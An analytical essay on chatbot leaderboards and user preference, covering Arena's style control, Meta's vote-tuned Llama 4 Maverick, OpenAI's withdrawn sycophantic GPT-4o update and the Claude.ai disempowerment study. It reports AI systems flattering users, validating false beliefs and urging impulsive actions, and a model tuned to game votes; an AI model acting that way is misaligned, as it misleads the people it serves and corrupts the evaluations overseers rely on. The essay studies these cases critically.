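In spring 2025, the leaderboard still listed the style-controlled ranking in a separate column beside the main rank, according to a copy of the table on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Grok-3 ranked first in the main column and third with style control.

Style control seems to have become the default by August 2025. On August 26, Arena announced in its changelog that the ranking for search-assisted answers would default to ordinary Bradley-Terry while it studied how style worked there, because style affected those votes differently. The announcement makes sense only if other rankings used style control by default. A tracking site's page on *Chatbot Arena* still labels the style-controlled text ranking the default view in October 2026. A smaller piece of evidence is *Text style control is out of sync*, in which andreferretti, a user of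 Arena's published data, reported that a model in Arena's top ten was missing from the style-controlled file. An Arena employee treated this as a fault and updated the file.

Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) points the other way, saying that the standard leaderboard "ranks on preference alone". That description doesn't fit a ranking if Arena subtracts part of what people preferred, though the writer may only have meant that the ranking leaves out fact-checking. The evidence as a whole makes it very likely that the main text ranking applies style control by default, and that the search ranking did not when Arena made its 2025 change.

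Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, so anyone who wants the unadjusted rankings can find them. But a visitor who reads that the standard ranking is based on preference alone has no reason to look for them. A label at the top of the table saying whether style control is applied would solve this problem.

### Careless voters

Surge AI thinks corrections of this kind are hopeless, and calls them an attempt at alchemy, "conjuring rigorous evaluation out of garbage inputs". Its main evidence is that its reviewers disputed 52 per cent of the votes in a sample of 500. The margin of error is only about 4 points, but the figure doesn't show how often the more polished answer won the disputed votes. If polish caused most of the errors, the more polished answer should have won well over half of those votes.

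Surge has a commercial stake, so its case would be much stronger with a breakdown that outsiders could check. Its two examples are good, though. Besides the cake pans, it describes a voter who preferred an answer that put one of Dorothy's lines in *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. Both voters could have found the right answer in a minute. Style control can't do much about such votes, because it adjusts for the average effects of length and formatting. Surge says the wrong answer about cake pans won because it looked more confident, and Arena doesn't measure confidence.

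Surge goes too far in saying that Arena has no quality control. Since September 2025 Arena has discarded votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Earlier that year it reported filtering out about 10 per cent of votes because many users had submitted the same prompt, and under 4 per cent because the user had tried to find out which model was answering. But none of these filters checks whether voters noticed errors, which was Surge's main concern.

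Zhao, Rush and Goyal examined how much careless voting could change Arena rankings in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024). They took 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models, assumed that all were sincere, and replaced some with random votes. When they replaced 10 per cent, one of the three models they followed rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed 21st. They chose fairly weak models that together appeared in under 10 per cent of the comparisons. Models with fewer comparisons change rank more easily, so the top of the ranking may be steadier. They also had no way to estimate how many real voters are careless.

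Random votes add noise but don't favour polished answers. If 45 per cent of careful voters prefer the polished answer and a tenth of all voters choose at random, the polished answer gets 45.5 per cent of the vote and loses. If that tenth always pick the answer that looks better, the polished answer gets 50.5 per cent and wins. Surge's complaint is about people who vote by looks, so the result of Zhao and colleagues doesn't directly support it.

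Zhao and colleagues also asked four computer science students to compare answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear instructions and unlimited time, and judged qualities such as reasoning and writing style separately. Their agreement ranged from −12 to 27, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement. Careful people can disagree about open questions almost as much as if they were guessing, so a reviewer's disagreement with a vote on such a question doesn't show that the voter was careless.

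Zhao and colleagues argue that these votes are still informative, because they may show that the models are about equally good for many everyday questions. They suggest asking voters for a reason, which would discourage random clicking and show Arena how often people choose an answer for its layout.

### Votes and purchases

Goedecke argues in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* that people who ask a question only to compare answers may be fooled by long, chatty ones, while people fixing a program will use whichever model gets it fixed fastest. He thinks this is why Claude did worse in the votes than its reputation in 2024 would suggest.

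The argument is plausible, but Goedecke relies on reputation and offers no data on what people used. He also gives a reason why voting by presentation could be sensible. When he asked Arena about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British-ruled India, he got two long answers that agreed on most points but stressed different ones, and he couldn't tell which was better. Someone in that position may as well vote for the answer that is easier to read.

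Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking that comes closer to ordinary use. People talk to a model of their choice in Scale's chat application, which occasionally offers them a comparison with another model. They can decline the comparison before seeing either answer. The conversation continues from the answer they prefer, so anyone who votes for the worse answer has to carry on from it.

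These users also tended to prefer longer answers. An answer won 67 per cent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20 per cent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. So people's taste for length doesn't come only from judging answers they don't need. But only 12.4 per cent of the requests were for code and 4 per cent for reasoning, so the data don't test Goedecke's claim about people at work.

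Scale AI also uses style control, but it measures length by the plain difference in tokens. A pair of answers with 2,200 and 2,000 tokens therefore has the same length difference as a pair with 500 and 300, while Arena's measure gives 0.05 for the longer pair and 0.25 for the shorter one. The two methods could reasonably adjust the same pair of answers by different amounts. With all of Scale's controls applied, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat moved from second to first.

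Scale also controls for loading time, and found that users preferred answers that took longer to load. It suspects that people take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that something it didn't measure could explain the pattern. One possible explanation is that slower models often reason before they answer. Scale found that the reasoning versions of Claude models did better on difficult questions, but the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second to seventh when Scale controlled for loading time alone. If users preferred slow answers partly because the reasoning was better, the adjustment removed credit for a real improvement, as it would with the maths answers that show their working.

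Scale's data also provide the best argument for style control. OpenAI's o3 often returned text without formatting when Scale's application called it, and it rose from ninth to fifth once Scale adjusted the ranking to remove the effect of formatting. A company building a product on o3 can get headings with one line of instructions, but instructions can't give the model more knowledge, so the adjusted ranking is more useful to that company. The unadjusted ranking may be more useful to someone who uses a finished chatbot.

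Arena has since moved towards measuring what people do. Its Agent Arena, which began in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks using signals such as whether users download the resulting files, ask for another attempt or express disapproval. These signals are closer to purchases than votes are, though a user might still download a file because it looks good and find the mistakes later.

### Arena's defence of its voters

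Arena says its voters are a mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Its FAQ defends this openness on the grounds that the best evaluations reflect people's lived experience and "not just expert opinion". Voters also write the questions themselves, so they know whether they wanted two sentences or a full explanation, while a reviewer who reads the question months later has to guess.

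In July 2026 Arena wrote that "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because a chatbot has to communicate well. It said its deeper worry was that a stylish answer might hide undeniable errors, and that it would now look for those errors directly. It had not taken this position in 2024, when it aimed to separate style from substance.

Arena samples comparisons at random and extracts the individual factual claims in both answers that can be checked on the web. AI systems with search tools estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a bigger gap counts as a stronger win. Arena then fits a single strength score for each model to the preference votes and the factual results together, with the factual results counting for 25 per cent.

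The comparison uses averages, so an answer doesn't lose simply for making more claims. If one answer makes no checkable claims, the other ties when its claims hold up and loses when they don't. This distinguishes useful detail from padding better than style control does, because an extra paragraph counts against an answer only if it is less reliable than the rest.

The first results suggest that voters often see errors. On the text ranking, 87 per cent of claims were true, and models averaged five claims per answer. If errors were independent, an answer with five claims would be error-free only about half the time (0.87 to the fifth power is 0.50). The real share should be higher because errors probably cluster in the same answers. Arena also admits that its checkers are more pedantic than most users. Models that people preferred were only slightly more factual, and most of the models that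 led on preference lost points as Arena raised the weight on facts.

The weak link between votes and accuracy supports Surge's complaint that votes are a poor guide to facts, but it doesn't show that polish is the cause. Voters may prefer answers that are clearer, more relevant or more complete. A refusal, for example, contains no false claims but is of little use.

The new method can't check advice that no website settles, and it can't detect when an answer leaves out something important. It also depends on AI judges. Arena has found that AI models prefer their own answers 70 per cent more often than people do, though checking one claim against the web is a narrower task than choosing a favourite. The 25 per cent weight is a value judgment. Arena says it chose a weight high enough to keep inaccurate models from the top while still respecting what people like. Someone looking for medical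 information might want 80 per cent, but the site doesn't offer that choice.

Style control seems to be on by default, but users have to switch on the factual adjustment. If Arena believes that rewarding style isn't wrong and that the real danger is hidden error, one would expect the opposite defaults. Arena may be cautious about a new method.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The clearest case of a developer building for votes is still Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. The experimental version on Arena ranked 30 places above the one the public could download. According to Surge, the Arena version answered the question "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis, without giving the time.

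In a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, Arena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the downloadable version to the ranking, and said it would update its rules.

The two versions of the model ranked thirty places apart, which is a very large gap. Part of it came from tone and formatting, since the experimental version fell when Arena controlled for them two weeks later. That fall doesn't show how much of the gap polish explains, and the versions may have differed in other ways too. A direct test would have shown voters the downloadable model's answers rewritten in the experimental version's style.

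Soon after the episode, Arena replied to critics of pre-release testing that any non-trivial gain in score "has to come from substantial model improvements". It mainly meant that a company testing many variants may get a lucky score for one, but the luck disappears as fresh votes come in. For Maverick, though, the claim is true only if longer, more cheerful answers are an improvement. A believer in consumer sovereignty could accept that they are, because voters chose them without knowing who had made them.

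Even so, that believer has good reason to object to what Meta did. A shop that displays one pair of shoes and delivers another cheats its customers, whether or not they have good taste. People who picked Maverick because of its rank got a model that voters liked much less.

It is also odd that Meta didn't release the version voters preferred. Meta may have expected people to tire of the style, as they partly did of warmth over a month in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Developers building on a downloadable model may also want plain output, or the tuned version may have been worse at other tasks. If Meta had released both versions under clear names, people's choices between them over several months would have been much better evidence of what they wanted than the votes.

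## When AI developers overrode what users liked

Unlike Arena, an AI developer can directly change the answers people get. OpenAI has twice withdrawn a version of ChatGPT that some users liked. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering. In August it removed GPT-4o altogether, then restored it after complaints and retired it in February 2026.

Flattery is only partly polish. A chatbot can sound cheerful without changing its content, but when it calls a rash plan brilliant, it changes its advice too. Developers therefore have a stronger case for overriding a taste for flattery than a taste for headings, because the user who enjoys the praise may be wrong about the plan.

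### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version praised people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

One likely cause was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update added to the signals OpenAI uses to score a model's answers in reinforcement learning. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

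The account doesn't give the weights OpenAI used, but an invented example shows why they matter. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If users' ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the total scores are

- honest answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w,
- flattering answer: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.8w.

The two tie when w is 0.4. Above that, training favours flattery, even though users' preferences haven't changed. Whoever sets w decides how much say users have. A developer therefore overrides users' taste to some degree whenever it rewards anything besides their approval, not only when it withdraws a product.

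Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test that gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, choices and usage with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it. The new version also did well on OpenAI's standard tests, though none of them measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none had explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns and launched the new version.

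After two days of wider use, OpenAI concluded that releasing the GPT-4o update had been a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began moving everyone back to the earlier version on Monday, including users who liked the new one.

OpenAI plainly set aside the A/B result that Monday, but it isn't clear how far it was overriding its users, because it also thanked the people who had spoken up about the problem. The test users and the people who complained may not have disagreed, since someone can enjoy an agreeable answer on the day and object a week later, after the model has called all of their ideas brilliant.

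In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. Ratings collected later would probably favor warmth less, since its appeal faded over the month in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. A believer in consumer sovereignty can accept this change because users are still the judges. But long-term satisfaction isn't quite the same as considered preference either, since a person who has come to depend on a flattering chatbot may report being satisfied with it for years.

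OpenAI claimed more authority when it promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even if A/B tests look good. It described its testers' work as partly a matter of "judgment and taste". In April the testers' taste was a better guide than the A/B test, but one success doesn't show how often testers object to things that users would go on liking. Testers may also impose their own preferences on users, as the choice architects in Cologne tended to do with other people.

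Blocking an update also makes it hard to tell whether the decision was right, because nobody learns whether users would have tired of the update. OpenAI plans an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers try some models before launch. This could help if the volunteers used a doubtful version for several weeks, though they would probably be keener on new models than most people.

OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't announced the April 2025 update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes lacked detail. It promised to announce even small changes in future. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a February 2026 update to the response style of GPT-5.2 Instant. That is an improvement, although few people who notice that their chatbot sounds different will think to look there.

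### Removing GPT-4o, restoring it and retiring it

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers after strong protests. In its later retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) says that some subscribers wanted more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The notice gives no reason for the original removal.

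The people who complained had used the model and could compare it with its replacement, so they knew more about what they were choosing than Arena voters do. They could also cancel their subscriptions. OpenAI gave way, roughly as Hutt thought producers should yield to buyers, but it restored the model only for paying users.

GPT-4o's reprieve lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people used. It also said that complaints about GPT-4o's earlier removal had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust warmth and enthusiasm.

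None of these reasons is about protecting users from GPT-4o. If they were OpenAI's only reasons, retiring the model overrode users' preferences but wasn't paternalistic, just as a shop isn't paternalistic when it stops stocking a product that sells slowly.

The figure of 0.1 per cent understates how much people liked GPT-4o's style. Only paying users could choose the model, but OpenAI seems to have counted the share among all users, including those with free accounts. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who had the option. Choosing GPT-4o also meant giving up whatever the newer models did better, so someone could prefer its warmth and still pick GPT-5.2 for its accuracy. *Who's in Charge?* cites a figure of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, so even 0.1 per cent would be 800,000 people.

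The figure is still good evidence that most users didn't want the older model as a whole enough to keep choosing it. A company can reasonably stop running a product for that reason, but it shouldn't conclude that hardly anyone wanted the tone.

OpenAI also retired a replacement, GPT-5.1, which it had offered partly in response to the complaints. The model left ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Old conversations with retired models now continue with newer ones.

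How long people could keep using GPT-4o depended on what kind of customer they were. The date for the oldest API version comes from 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet also known as QbitAI. The final date comes from Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a post on a small web-design and technology blog. (The API is the service through which developers build OpenAI's models into their own software.)

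| How people used GPT-4o | End of access |
|---|---|
| Choosing it in ChatGPT on a personal subscription | 13 February 2026 |
| Through custom versions of ChatGPT at businesses and universities | 3 April 2026 |
| The original May 2024 version, through the API | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o through the API generally | 14 January 2027 |

OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that large organisations and universities can switch on some older models for a limited period while they adapt their work. Businesses may need longer because switching can break their software, but the individual subscribers who had asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4o because they liked its manner got the shortest extension.

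Some of them are still campaigning. 量子位 reports that on 7 October 2026 a campaigner who posts as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, without its training data or methods. OpenAI would not have to keep running the model. He complained that OpenAI called GPT-4o too old to keep but too valuable to let go.

Under the proposal, other companies would have GPT-4o's weights and could offer the model to people who want it, whatever OpenAI thought of its style. But OpenAI could no longer correct a harmful version for everyone within days, as it did in April 2025.

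VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one observer's view that the campaign to keep the model was itself evidence of a problem, because the model had catered to people so well that they resisted its retirement. Sellers can shape the preferences they then satisfy, but people also protest when a café closes. If protest counts as proof of manipulation, users have no way to show that they really liked something. The campaign shows that some people wanted to decide for themselves whether to keep using the model, but it shows very little about whether the model was good for them.

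OpenAI now retires models routinely. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* reports that GPT-5.6 will leave ChatGPT on 23 December 2026. OpenAI's stated reason this time is to free computing capacity, and it says it generally retires models two generations back. One user complained that GPT-6 summarises too much, and another called GPT-5.6 the last great writing model. Users who care about style have to hope that the next model suits them.

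### Whose approval the published rules follow

OpenAI publishes a document on how its models should behave, the Model Spec, which it says explicitly discourages sycophancy and includes principles of honesty and transparency. The rule against sycophancy was in place before the April update, but it failed because OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process and trusted the A/B result over its testers' doubts. OpenAI itself wrote that its goals need strong evaluations behind them.

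Under Anthropic's constitution, a user's reliance on the model is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. In practice, the two companies use several standards and let different people decide.

| Rule or practice | Which preference it follows | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's thumbs-up signal | What users like now | Users, with OpenAI choosing its weight |
| OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction | What users still like later | Users, with OpenAI choosing how to measure it |
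| OpenAI's "Friendly" style and warmth controls | What each user wants now | The user, within OpenAI's limits |
| OpenAI's rule against sycophancy | None directly | OpenAI, through training and tests |
| Anthropic's rule on reliance | What the user would endorse on reflection | Anthropic and its model, by estimating it |

The approach in the last row is based most directly on the user's considered judgement, but it gives the user less say than the warmth control does. The developer and the model have to guess from a conversation what the user would endorse on reflection, and a user who disagrees with the guess can be told that they haven't reflected enough. OpenAI's controls avoid this problem, but they can't help someone who chooses badly in a hurry.

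The standards are easier to combine for tone than for advice. A user who sets warmth to its highest level and asks whether to resign without another job should get a warm reply that still raises the question of how they will pay rent, because the setting affects only the model's tone and the rule against sycophancy covers what it says about the plan. Tone and content are harder to separate when someone shows a chatbot a poem and wants encouragement, because warmth is much of what they asked for.

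OpenAI's two accounts of the April episode discuss tone and agreement but not length or headings. Prioritizing tone and agreement seems right, because people may not notice when a chatbot agrees with them too much. They can see at once when an answer has too many bullet points, and OpenAI's custom instructions already let them ask for plain prose.

### What Claude.ai users rated highly

*Who's in Charge?*, cited earlier for its finding about thumbs-up ratings, offers the most evidence on this last problem. It analysed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot site. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

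A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these things to happen. A small Claude model first removed conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales:

- reality distortion, as when the AI confirms a user's belief in a plot against them,
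- value judgement distortion, as when a user asks the AI to decide whether they are a good person,
- action distortion, as when a user sends a partner whatever message the AI writes.

Where the potential for harm was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message they had sent.

The most common kind of severe potential, reality distortion, appeared in only 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. It came mostly from the AI validating what users already believed, and much less from invented facts. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those on software development. This supports treating users' taste for agreement differently depending on the setting, since a friendly tone poses little risk to someone asking about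 a spreadsheet.

To measure users' opinions, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from 2024 and 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| What Claude found in the conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, on any of the three scales | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
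| Signs that the user had made a value judgement that wasn't their own | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

This pattern resembles the informed-chooser test. Users who had come to believe something false were pleased, usually because they didn't know it was false, while users who regretted sending a message knew what had gone wrong and weren't pleased. The comparison is partly circular, though, because Opus used regret as one of the signs to identify the second group, and people who say they regret following a chatbot's advice would be expected to rate it badly.

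The ratings also can't show that people liked the disempowering part, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more challenging reply. The pattern did hold across subjects, so it isn't just that people rate more kindly when they talk about relationships. The researchers interpret the ratings to mean that people didn't find these conversations noticeably unpleasant, at least in the short term. That claim is well supported, but it is weaker than saying people prefer to be disempowered.

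Two of the study's four researchers work at Anthropic, whose models did the grading and whose product supplied the conversations. Anthropic also publishes the standard of reflection that the results seem to support. If users' approval is a poor guide to their interests, a developer has more reason to rely on its own judgement. But the researchers also reported results unflattering to Anthropic. Potentially disempowering conversations became more common in the rated sample during 2025, with a rise around the time of two Claude releases, though the researchers couldn't say why. They also published their prompts, so others can apply the same definitions to other chatbots.

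The grading deserves some doubt, whoever did it. Opus's grades were within one level of human raters' grades over 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-level scale, two grades picked at random would be that close 62.5 per cent of the time.

In a further experiment, the researchers had Opus judge single replies to 360 prompts written to tempt a model into taking over. Opus sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with identical advice, depending on whether the reply added a phrase such as "but you know best". The phrase may remind users that the decision is theirs, or they may skip over it as a politeness. If they skip over it, a standard meant to look past pleasing presentation was rewarding a different kind of presentation.

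That experiment tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people would favour and supplies a reward signal in training. Anthropic had trained this one to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The researchers generated up to 32 replies to each prompt and selected the one the model scored highest. This did not much change the rate of disempowering replies. Unlike raw thumbs-up ratings, which appeared to favour such replies, Anthropic's training signal did little to encourage or discourage them.

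*Who's in Charge?* also warns that an AI risks disempowering users when it replaces their value judgements with its own, however kindly. It adds that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, since patients reasonably defer to doctors. A developer that decides which tone its users would endorse on reflection runs the same risk, and does so for all of them at once.

### Settings as an alternative

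The opposing view is that users should adjust chatbots to suit themselves, so that nobody needs to decide for them. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes this argument most fully in *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*. He argues that autonomy takes more than freedom from influence, because people have limited attention and a system that remembers what they like lets them get what they want with less effort. They can still reject its suggestions, he says, as a driver can ignore a navigation app.

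ITIF's history also shows that people will put effort and money into presentation. In the 1990s and 2000s they chose desktop themes, built their own Yahoo home pages and spent several billion dollars a year on ringtones. Ringtones don't improve phone calls, but they pass Quiggin's test for a real taste because people bought them separately, and no telephone company had to decide whether buyers would endorse them on reflection.

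ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, among donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. ITIF recommends light regulation of personalisation, which would benefit most of these companies. Its argument therefore shouldn't rest on ITIF's authority, though much of it holds up without that.

ITIF argues against regulators who would restrict what AI systems may remember or infer, though it accepts that governments should act against personalisation that manipulates people or exploits vulnerable users. The main limit of its argument is that it doesn't discuss flattery or a developer's choice of default tone, so a developer could agree with all of it and still withdraw the April update.

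In *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?* (2024), Joshi, a fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, thinks that an assistant that never challenges its user could weaken the user's autonomy. She still wants users to choose how agreeable their assistant is. She argues that companies have little commercial reason to build in disagreement, and that regulators can't easily police it because the user and the chatbot write each conversation together and often discuss intimate matters. She wants companies to supply the controls and users to demand them.

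The usual reply is that few people change defaults. ITIF partly concedes this when it says that manual customisation became hard to sustain as online services grew, and that companies turned to inferring what people wanted. It also cites Netflix's report that recommendations drove over 80 per cent of viewing, which Castro offers as proof that recommendations are useful. The figure could also mean that people mostly watch what is put in front of them.

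How much a style setting reduces the developer's power depends on how many people use it. Suppose 600 of a company's 1,000 users would be better off with a warm style and 400 with a plain one. If only 5 per cent of badly matched users change the setting, a warm default leaves 380 people with the wrong style and a plain default leaves 570, a difference of 190. If 90 per cent change it, the numbers are 40 and 60, a difference of only 20.

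OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing how many people have changed ChatGPT's warmth setting, and in which direction. Low use would be hard to interpret, because people who are happy with the default also leave it alone. OpenAI would learn more by asking every new user once which style they want. ITIF warns that constant permission requests wear people out, but one question about tone is a small burden.

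Settings are least useful to the people critics of flattery worry about most. Someone who wants shorter answers knows it and can look for the setting, but someone whose chatbot keeps confirming that the neighbours are spying on them has no reason to make it less agreeable. In the Claude.ai data, such users tended to click thumbs-up.

Automatic personalisation removes the effort but doesn't solve this. A system that learns each user's taste from their reactions will learn to flatter the people who reward flattery, repeating for each of them the mistake OpenAI made in April 2025. It would also be harder to catch, because in April the whole service changed at once and many people noticed, but a chatbot that slowly grew more agreeable with one user might give nobody else a reason to complain. A setting that the user can see and change at least leaves a record of what they asked for.
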